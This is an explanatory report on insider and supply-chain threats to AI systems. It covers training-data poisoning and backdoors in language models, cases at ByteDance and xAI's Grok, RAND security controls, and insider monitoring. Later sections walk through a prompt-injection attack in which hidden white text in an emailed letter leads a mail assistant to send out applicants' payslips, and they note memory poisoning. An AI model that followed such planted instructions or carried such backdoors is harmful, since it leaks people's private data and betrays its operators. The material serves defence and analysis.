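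The bank could also study residuals, the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. If the contractor had hidden the 60 defaults, the model would predict almost no defaults among that employer's staff, but about 15% of them would still default. This gap would be a clear sign, but it would appear only after the bank had lent the money. Hall also suggests removing training rows that make the model less accurate. The 200 altered loans would stay in the data, because they do not reduce its accuracy.

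Hall's most promising check against a hidden rule is to run an older, simpler model beside the new one and send any application on which their results differ sharply to a person. An old model that wasn't trained on the altered loans shouldn't favour applications with the trigger, and the bank doesn't need to know what the trigger is. If the results differed that much on 2% of 30,000 applications a year, somebody would have 600 extra files to read, nearly all of them unrelated to the hidden rule. The check also depends on the insider having had no access to the old model or its data.

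Hall did not test any of these checks. O'Reilly's later book chapter also says that textbook assessment of a model will not detect such attacks, and recommends specialised debugging.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Planting a backdoor in a large language model can take a far smaller share of its training data than the 0.2% of loans altered above. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

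The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and they trained three models for every combination, for 72 models in all.

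They then gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its continuations were. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and the larger models were no harder to poison. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The clean text probably offers little protection because, as with the impossible applicant, it hardly ever contains the trigger and so does little to counteract what the model has learned about it. But it can have some effect. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

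The result also held for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. The researchers taught an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000, and the model still did about as well on standard tests. This experiment matters more for insiders, because companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, although researchers know less about how practical that would be.

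The largest model in the main experiment was small by today's standards, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the safety training that companies normally do before release. The figure of 250 also cannot be used to estimate how many loans it would take to rig a lending model, because lending models learn in a different way.

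Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any poisoned documents into a company's training set, not producing enough of them. An outsider who publishes a poisoned web page can't be sure that the company will collect it and not filter it out, whereas an employee who prepares the training data can add it directly and check that it stays.

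### Finding a backdoor afterwards

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the inspector has known clean and poisoned models to compare. The other works backward from the model to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly as models grew.

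Neither method solves the problem for large language models, which Reese and colleagues call "a security crisis" because there are far too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also found no reliable way to remove a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance, or to confirm that it was gone.

Inspecting the training data may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model failed to filter out the attack's poisoned examples, even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the backdoor did. Other researchers trained a backdoor into models using data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The models learned the backdoor by generalising from related examples.

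Poisoned data can also do harm without any trigger. In a study described in AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors but scored normally on standard tests.

Even if the bank finds a hidden rule, it may not know whether anyone planted it. The TrojAI teams found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, which they called "natural" trojans. The shortcut that ruined the bank's earlier model, learned from scan dates, was of this kind. An insider who left those dates in on purpose could call it an oversight, and the bank would find it hard to prove otherwise.

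### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, people on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged model training because he or she was unhappy with how the company divided resources. They said the sabotage involved a cluster of more than 8,000 advanced chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

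According to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, and had told the intern's university and industry associations. But it said the intern worked on advertising technology and had no experience in its AI Lab. It also said its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected, and that the reports about the chips and the losses were exaggerated.

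The cost is still unclear. Rogelberg's (2024) *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* mentions $10 million of damage in its headline, but Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* notes that ByteDance did not give a figure. The method is uncertain too. Yicai Global writes that the company confirmed the use of malicious code, while Chen's account of the same statement mentions only interference. Most of what is known comes from ByteDance, which had an interest in making the damage sound small.

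Even by the company's account, a junior employee disrupted training. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) comments that technology companies often give interns critical roles and need stronger security. The case is weaker evidence about backdoors, because people tend to notice when disrupted training stops them from getting the model they wanted, whereas a backdoor works only if the team is satisfied with the model and releases it.

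### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 users found that its standing instructions, which xAI let them read, told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help, and xAI reversed it.

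A more serious change followed on 14 May, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to X users. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's statement, reproduced by IT-Online, said this broke its policies and core values. This time xAI had a review process, but whoever made the change got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to make its review stricter, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's instructions on GitHub. It did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

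By xAI's account, the person behind the May change fits the definition of an insider, assuming they had legitimate access. The February employee is harder to classify, because Babuschkin's explanation suggests that the employee meant well and doesn't make clear whether any rule required confirmation. If none did, the employee may have used poor judgement without doing anything unauthorised.

Outsiders also have to take the company's word for which changes it authorised. Fortune (2025) reported in July that users had noticed Grok's answers moving to the right, and that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, traced this to new instructions from xAI. To a user, that looks much like the February change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants have influenced Grok's answers for political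 reasons. This does not show that xAI's account of May is false. A change ordered by the owner is authorised, so it would not count as an insider's act even if it misled users as badly as an unauthorised one.

Banerjee and Aarne are especially worried about executives, because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. They also consider junior engineers who work directly on training a risk, because these engineers can reach the data and the weights while attracting less attention.

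Both Grok changes came to light quickly because they affected output that the public could see. An instruction with subtler effects in a private system might go unnoticed for much longer. At the bank, only the loan officer reads the assistant's summaries, and he has no reason to ask what instructions the operator gave it.

### Cases from 2026

The Poison Fountain project encourages people to put corrupted material, such as program code with subtle errors, on web pages so that AI companies collect it as training data. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people run it and that some of them work for major American AI companies. The organisers took encouragement from the 250-document study. Anyone with a website can use this method, so the employees involved don't meet the definition of an insider unless they also misuse the access their employers give them.

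In November, Microsoft researchers described how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's commands (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, *Trained to betray*, 2026). Their research covers what an attacker could do through material that a company gets from others.

### Whether insiders are the likeliest poisoners

A common argument is that insiders are the people most likely to poison a model, because poisoning requires write access (permission to change data) and many employees have this access with little oversight.

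The claim about write access is true of the bank but not of most large language models. The bank's training loans are in private storage, so an outsider would need to break in, steal a password or deceive someone. Much of a language model's training data comes from the public web, where anybody can write. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who had no access to the Chinese company DeepSeek but placed text in public code repositories. Training on that text led DeepSeek's R1 model to drop its safety rules. Outsiders can sometimes influence fine-tuning too, for instance by giving a thumbs-up to bad answers from a chatbot that is trained on users' ratings. Most fine-tuning data is private, however, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less carefully than web data.

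The claim about oversight rests mostly on experience. Hall wrote that many employees, consultants and contractors at many companies could change training data "with little oversight", but he gave no numbers. The ByteDance and Grok cases fit his description, as does the view of practitioners in earlier interviews that security was somebody else's job. Companies may have improved since 2019, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

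Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the likelihood of an attack depends on more than access. It also depends on how many people could try, how many want to, and how often they succeed. Suppose 50 employees can change a language model's training data, and a million outsiders publish pages that are included in it. If one employee in 1,000 and one outsider in 100,000 try to poison the data each year, employees make an average of 0.05 attempts a year and outsiders make 10. Outsiders then make 200 times as many attempts, even though each employee is 100 times as likely to try. An insider's attempt is much more likely to work, so successes could be divided more evenly. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

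Banerjee and Aarne rate hostile states as the most likely attackers on the most advanced models and insiders as moderately likely. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the groups overlap, since a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or stolen data. That may be right for a leading AI company, but it doesn't apply to a lender, where an attacker who poisons a model can profit directly from loans that nobody intends to repay.

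The argument seems right for systems that learn from private records, like the bank's, and probably for most fine-tuning, but it is wrong for the web text used in early training, which outsiders can alter more easily.

### What the lack of proven cases means

There seems to be no proven public case of an insider planting a backdoor in a model that people went on to use. Reese and colleagues reviewed insider incidents and found mainly theft, including alleged thefts of source code from Tesla and Yahoo. ByteDance was the more unusual case. There is no reliable count of poisoning in general. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports finding no figure for how often it happens in any analyst report or survey it checked. Vectra AI sells security products, so it would have had good reason to publish an alarming figure if it had found one.

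One explanation is that such attacks are rare. A dishonest employee usually has simpler options. The loan officer can approve a friend's application himself, and the data scientist can copy the loan files and sell them. A backdoor takes more skill, may disappear when the bank retrains the model, and benefits the employee only if somebody later uses the trigger.

The other explanation is that insiders have planted backdoors and nobody has noticed. The known cases came to light through disrupted training or strange public answers, and a well-made backdoor causes neither. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against backdoors if few of them ever become public. If each backdoor had a 5% chance of becoming public and insiders had planted 20, there would be about a 36% chance of hearing about none of them. With 100 backdoors, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. But if each had only a 1% chance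 of becoming public, there would be about a 37% chance that all 100 had stayed hidden. Nobody knows the true rate, so the lack of reports is some evidence against a large number of planted backdoors and very little evidence against a few.

For the bank, rarity is the more likely explanation, since theft and dishonest approvals are much easier than planting a backdoor. But the bank shouldn't count on finding a backdoor by inspecting the finished model. It has a better chance of catching the data scientist when she alters the 200 loans, because it can still compare her version with a correct one.

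## Limiting and watching what one person can do

A correct copy of the training loans helps the bank only if the data scientist cannot edit it and a colleague compares it with hers. More generally, the bank can limit what each person can do alone, and it can record what they do. A limit can stop a harmful act, but a record helps only if somebody reads it in time. Google's log recorded Ding's uploads for 19 months before anyone found them.

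Most of these controls are older than modern AI. The American research organisation RAND (2024) adapted them in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Here is how seven controls would work at the bank.

| Control | How it works | An act it blocks | An act it only records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each person gets only the access a task requires | The data scientist edits the original loan records | She copies loans that she is allowed to read |
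| Separation of duties | Different people do different stages of a sensitive job | She passes her own model | The tester passes a model despite a bad result |
| Two-person approval | A sensitive action needs a second authorised person's consent | The operator changes the assistant's instructions alone | Two colleagues agree on a dishonest change |
| Copying limits | The system restricts how much data can leave the place that holds the weights | Someone sends out a very large model overnight | Someone sends out small pieces over many months |
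| Signed provenance | Data, code and models carry a record of their origin that nobody can alter unnoticed | The platform engineer swaps in a different model | The data scientist signs training code that flips labels |
| Vetting | The bank checks people's backgrounds before hiring them and again later | A convicted loan fraudster gets a job approving loans | An employee runs up gambling debts |
| Removing leavers' access | The bank closes accounts and cancels keys when somebody leaves | A former operator logs in from a new job | The operator downloads files a week before leaving |

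### Less access, for less time

Least privilege is hardest to apply to people whose job is to change things. The contractor's workers have to edit labels, so the bank can't remove that permission, but it can limit each worker to a share of the files. If it divides the files at random among ten workers, each sees about 6 of the 60 defaults among the favoured employer's staff. A worker who marks those 6 as repaid lowers the apparent default rate from 15% to 13.5%, whereas one worker with all the files could lower it to zero.

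Access can also expire. With just-in-time access, people receive permission only for a particular task. The platform engineer could have access to the loan store for a two-hour repair and lose it afterwards, so a thief with the engineer's password usually couldn't open the store. RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to the systems around a model's weights.

A case at Anthropic shows why contractors' access needs limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They used it to access Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of the problem after an outside tip in April 2026 and contained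 it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data. If the key had worked only with the models the job required, the contractors probably could not have used Mythos Preview, even with the flaw.

### Whether a second person notices

In a report on its security measures from May 2025, Anthropic describes two-person approval for access to its weights. It works like this:

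1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person authorises the request.
4. The access ends automatically after a limited time.

A thief who takes over one account still needs the physical key and a colleague's consent. But this protection fails if people can bypass the process, as someone did with xAI's review of Grok's instructions. RAND warns in particular about features that force a change through and about people editing files directly instead of using the normal tools.

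Approvers also miss things. Suppose each one misses 30% of bad changes. If two approvers judge independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad changes. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 30%. Most pairs are probably somewhere in between. For example, 20% of bad changes might look fine to anyone who reads the release report, and each approver might independently miss 12.5% of the rest. Each approver then misses 30% overall, and the pair misses about 21%.

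The 9% figure applies only when two people besides the data scientist approve her release. If she asks one colleague, two people are involved but only the colleague is checking, so it is easy to count the approvers wrongly.

The bank could make the two approvers less likely to make the same mistake by giving them different evidence. One approver could compare the training loans with the originals while the other runs the old and new models side by side. If both read the same report of 95% accuracy, both will miss a hidden rule. The bank could also submit a deliberately bad change now and then, stop it before release, and count how often one or both approvers noticed.

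### Making weights slow to copy

RAND recommends that even authorised people work with weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher who needs only the model's answers can send it text and get text back. A researcher who needs to run unusual code can use a machine that limits how much data comes out. For work that requires full access, RAND suggests computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device.

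In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte a month, so one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a 1-terabyte model. RAND also suggests capping the number of accounts with this access, for instance at 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 would need 20 months.

However, a thief may not need the whole model, because a compressed copy can still work well. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. One researcher could copy that much in a little over eight years, and someone using 50 accounts could do it in two months. The limit protects well against a single insider but much less well against someone who has broken into many accounts.

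Some of the experts thought companies could introduce such limits with little disruption, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work. Anthropic had preliminary limits in place by May 2025 and expected to lower them over time. It reported that the limits also helped it detect problems, because it had to work out what data was leaving its systems.

Limits on how fast data can be copied out would give the bank almost no protection, because its lending model is only 4 megabytes. Even under RAND's tightest example limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, someone could copy the whole model in ten hours, so the bank has to control who can open the file.

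### What a signature can show

Signed records would help if the data scientist trained her model from a private copy of the program. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a file, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody changes the file afterwards, the check fails. The bank could use signatures as follows:

1. The employee who checks the training loans signs the finished set.
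2. The data scientist signs each change to the training program.
3. A machine that she cannot log in to trains the model from those signed inputs, then signs a record that lists them along with the model's checksum.
4. The live system refuses to load a model without a valid record.

This blocks models trained anywhere else. But a signature only shows which key somebody used, so a dishonest change can still have a valid signature. If the data scientist signs a program containing a line that flips the 60 labels, every step succeeds, and a colleague has to read and understand that line to catch the change. Whoever controls the training machine's key can sign anything, so the platform engineer should not hold it alone.

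Anthropic requires signed changes to the code that protects its weights. It also checks signatures on the software it builds, using SLSA, a public framework for securing the steps between source code and a finished program. RAND suggests keeping a protected reference copy of all security software and comparing it often with the copies in use. RAND was concerned with theft, but it notes that the same method could protect a system from tampering.

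### Staff who join, stay and leave

A background check at hiring can keep out a person with a record of fraud, but not someone who turns against their employer later. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to model weights or other sensitive systems. An employee could still decide to steal just after one screening and have almost six months before the next.

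Companies can cheaply reduce the risk from employees who leave. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting technical know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how feasible various attacks were. The experts rated attacks through former employees as feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

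If the bank closed the data scientist's account on her last day, the link she made for the contractor would still work, because it doesn't require an account. The database password that five people share would also stay the same. The bank therefore needs a list of the keys and links each person has created or used, and a contract that requires the labelling company to report when its workers leave. These measures can't recover files that someone has already copied or erase what they remember.

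### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped its controls into five levels in 2024, according to the attackers that each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of their effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
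| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. The levels don't address insiders until level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. At level 3, at most 100 people can run their own code on the weights with restricted output, at most 50 can work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

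According to RAND, level 5 was not achievable in 2024, and no company could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. The levels are based on expert judgement rather than counts of successful break-ins, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Their views ranged from thinking level 3 would stop everybody to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

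The levels also apply only to theft of weights. A company could reach level 3 and still have weak protection against an employee who poisons its training data.

### What companies and RAND have said since

Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered "basic" insiders and excluded "sophisticated" ones, terms it defined by access rather than skill. Basic insiders have no access to the systems that process weights, while sophisticated insiders have lasting access or can request it for a limited time. Even an engineer with no skill at theft counts as sophisticated if the job involves weights, so the standard did not cover the people best placed to copy them. Two-person approval still applied to those people, and it probably gives more protection than their exclusion suggests.

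The company later changed what it promises. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says developers will likely need security roughly at RAND's level 4 once their models can do certain dangerous things, such as replacing the few experts able to design new biological weapons. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. The argument is coherent, but the resulting policy leaves the weights less protected than Anthropic thinks they may need to be.

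Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees. It also recommends that controls on misuse apply to everyone in a company, including the chief executive. This would address the concern that executives can override the checks on everyone else, if a company can find someone willing to enforce the controls on them.

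The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3, but this is one commentator's estimate, and outsiders cannot easily test it.

In RAND's 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five levels to know-how, which limits on copying do little to protect. They rely mainly on compartments, which divide sensitive knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, companies informally limit research to the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, just-in-time access and software that monitors behaviour. The researchers warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access can undo this separation by showing people material from compartments they don't belong to.

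Level 4 requires two people for access to the most sensitive knowledge. It also requires staff to take holidays and rotate jobs, since problems can surface when the person who usually does the work is away. If the bank's data scientist had been altering the loans each time she retrained the model, a colleague who retrained it during her holiday would get noticeably different results for the applicants she favoured.

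### Why most flagged employees would be innocent

Monitoring software compares what people do with what they or their colleagues usually do, and flags anything unusual. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious, and its software flags 90% of malicious staff and 1% of honest staff. On average it flags 4.5 malicious people and about 50 honest ones, so only about 8% of flagged people are malicious. The share is this low, even though the software is very good by most standards, because honest staff outnumber malicious staff 999 to 1.

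Running the detector often makes this worse. If the company ran it every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag about 11% of honest staff, or some 570 people, at least once a year. In practice it would probably flag fewer people but flag the same ones repeatedly, such as those who work at night or have just changed roles.

Fewer false alarms would make flags much more reliable. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest staff, about 47% of flagged people would be malicious. The 90% detection rate is generous, and a company would struggle to measure its own rate because it cannot count the insiders it never caught. A flag is a good reason to review what someone did, but suspending them on that basis would be hard to justify.

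### How Google chose which actions to audit

Judging an action by the work around it can reduce false alarms. Huber, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine Grained Insider Risk Detection*, tried this with Google's support agents, human employees who answer customers' requests, called tickets, and can look up customers' private data. Whose data an employee should open depends on the tickets that arrive, so it can't be set out in a fixed list.

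The system works in three steps:

1. It turns the employees' activity logs into a network that links each action to the employee, customer and ticket involved.
2. For each sensitive action, such as a search of a customer's data, it gathers connected actions that happened close to it in time.
3. It ranks these groups of actions, and auditors read the ones at the top.

In the paper's example, an employee opened a ticket about a customer, took over the ticket, and searched that customer's data about four minutes later. The ticket explains the search, which would otherwise need another explanation.

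Huber and colleagues had too few confirmed cases to train an ordinary classifier, so they tried two ways of ranking groups of actions. In the first, they looked for groups similar to two cases they already considered interesting. In the second, they altered normal groups to look suspicious, trained a classifier to tell these from the originals, and picked the real groups that the classifier rated most like the altered ones.

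They tested the system on a week of data with more than 95,000 groups of actions by around 3,100 employees. Two auditors rated the top 50 groups from each method. The similarity ranking found 38 worth auditing, whether it used simple counts of actions or a neural network. The classifier found 32 with simple counts and 29 with the neural network. Of 50 groups chosen at random, only one was worth auditing.

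This is a large improvement on random checks. However, "worth auditing" included cases where an employee had not followed guidelines or a tool had failed to record something properly, so the system did not necessarily find 38 insiders. Huber and colleagues do not report how many cases, if any, involved malice.

The study also doesn't show how much the system missed. If one random group in 50 was worth auditing, about 1,900 of the 95,000 were, and the auditors read 50. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and the researchers' range of 0.7% to 9% implies between about 700 and 8,600 groups worth auditing. They also point out that the similarity method may keep finding cases like the ones it started with.

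The bank could use this method for its loan officer, since each file he opens should match an application assigned to him. It would be much less useful for the data scientist, who has good reason to read all 100,000 training loans at once. Her logs would look the same if she were stealing the data.

### Whether companies can afford to slow down

Approvals and restricted access take time. If the bank's staff make 20 sensitive changes a week and an approver spends 15 minutes on each, approvals take five hours a week. Staff can lose much more time waiting. If the approver looks at requests only on Fridays, the data scientist may lose most of a week, and she has gone around slow procedures before.

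Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition decides the matter. AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters investigation quotes his post on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) partly supports him. Two OpenAI employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

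OpenAI, asked about employees' concerns, said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

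If the report about August is right, OpenAI gave up a lot of engineering time for security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its leaders cannot do so. But the report relies on one anonymous source. The move also suggests that the company still had a lot of security work to do. DePue had left four months earlier, so he may have been right about the years he saw, and the company may have changed since.

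RAND's experts disagreed in a similar way in 2026. They generally accepted that security was necessary and that strict controls had drawbacks, but differed over whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks at a particular organisation. Better tools can reduce the drawbacks. A researcher who can get answers from a model without reading its weights loses little by having no access to them. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, which saves time, although an AI reviewer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the human reviewer.

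### Whether monitoring silences staff

A company that records who reads which document can also find out who is gathering evidence of wrongdoing. If an employee opens safety reports outside her usual work and copies them before resigning, her recorded activity will look much the same whether she plans to sell them or take them to a regulator. The company also decides which contacts its rules allow, which was in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three researchers. Staff who know this may not report wrongdoing.

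Some of RAND's recommendations add to the problem. Its 2024 report suggests that a company might warn employees that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even when the cause is negligence. A data scientist who discovers that she has shared the wrong folder then has a reason to hide the mistake. RAND gives better advice on lost laptops, recommending that reporting be easy and free of blame. At level 4, the 2026 report adds reviews of what staff publish, rules on social media and a duty to report relationships.

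When staff keep quiet about their concerns, it harms security as well as the staff themselves. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information. If a company frightens its staff, they may be less likely to report such behaviour or to send emails like those from the two OpenAI employees.

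The objection is weak against a log of who opens the weights, which reveals little about anyone's opinions, but strong against software that reads private messages, which reveals a great deal. Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development could resemble either kind of monitoring, depending on what the company counts as critical.

As a safeguard, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a way for whistleblowers to report wrongdoing and protection for those who do. They place both at level 2, so a company following their levels would have them before it starts monitoring behaviour at level 3. RAND's 2024 report includes a programme for reporting security risks to a company's leaders, but that is little help to someone whose complaint is about those leaders. Nobody seems to have measured how much monitoring discourages reports, or how much whistleblower protection offsets that effect.

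The bank could also apply two-person approval to its monitoring. Before the security team searched a named employee's records, someone outside that employee's line of management would have to agree, and the log would record who searched and why. Staff would need a way to contact the regulator without the bank monitoring them.

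## Operators and users: settings, permissions and shared data

Least privilege applies to programs as well as people, including the bank's rented assistant. Even if the vendor trained the assistant well and nobody has tampered with it, it can leak loan files because of how the bank sets it up. As the operator, the bank decides which data and accounts the assistant can reach, what it may do without asking, and whether its server is open to the internet. The loan officer, as a user, decides what to paste into it or into a chatbot the bank hasn't approved.

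### An assistant that reads the mail

Suppose the operator connects the assistant to the loan officer's mailbox, so that it can summarise new applications and answer routine questions. It may read all his mail, open attachments from anyone and send messages. There is a good reason for each permission, but together they let a stranger take data out of the bank:

1. An applicant emails a letter that seems to come from an employer. A line of white text in it instructs the assistant to find other applicants' payslips and send them to an outside address.
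2. The loan officer asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The assistant opens the letter, and the model receives the officer's request and the hidden line as one stretch of text.
4. If the model follows the hidden line, the assistant searches the mailbox and finds the payslips.
5. It sends them out, and the officer reads an ordinary summary.

Removing any one of the three permissions blocks this leak, even if the model would have followed the instruction.

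| Permission removed | Why the leak fails | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private mail | The assistant has only the letter, which the attacker wrote | Answers that draw on earlier correspondence |
| Opening outsiders' documents | The hidden line never reaches the model | Summaries of applicants' letters |
| Sending messages | The payslips stay inside the bank | Automatic replies |

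*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, reports that practitioners now assume that if an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, nothing the model does will make it safe.

The bank should probably remove the assistant's ability to send email, since it rents the assistant to read outsiders' letters. The assistant could save its replies as drafts for the officer to send. Data could still leak by other routes after email is switched off. In 2025 Microsoft confirmed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant, known as EchoLeak, that could leak data without a click from the user. The program that displayed Copilot's answer automatically fetched an image from a web address, and the address itself could contain stolen text. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An operator therefore has to check every route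 by which data could leave, including web links, calendar invitations and shared folders.

Separating the permissions in time can fail too. The operator might let the assistant read outside letters in the morning and private mail in the afternoon, but never both in one session. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap when the assistant has a long-term memory. A hidden line in a letter can make the assistant store a rule, which it may treat as trusted guidance in a later session even though an outsider wrote it. The operator would also have to control what enters the memory, or switch the memory off.

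Another setting determines which senders the system trusts. If it trusts all mail from the bank's own addresses, an insider or someone who has stolen an employee's password can send the same instruction and avoid the limits on outside mail.

A filter that examines only a document's text cannot determine whether an agent should follow an instruction in it, because that depends on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

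Blocking the leak still leaves other attacks possible. For example, a hidden line of text could make the assistant describe an income as confirmed, even if the assistant can't read private mail or send messages.

### Why nobody can patch prompt injection like SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called it dangerous to compare the two. To many security specialists, prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an old and solved problem.

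SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL can change the command and perhaps read the whole database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with blank slots and the database treats anything in a slot as data.

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and an outsider's document as one sequence of tokens, with no separate slot for data, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the document as data or train the model to give it less authority. Both make the model less likely to follow instructions in the document, but neither prevents it from doing so. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them. Programmers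 can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable".

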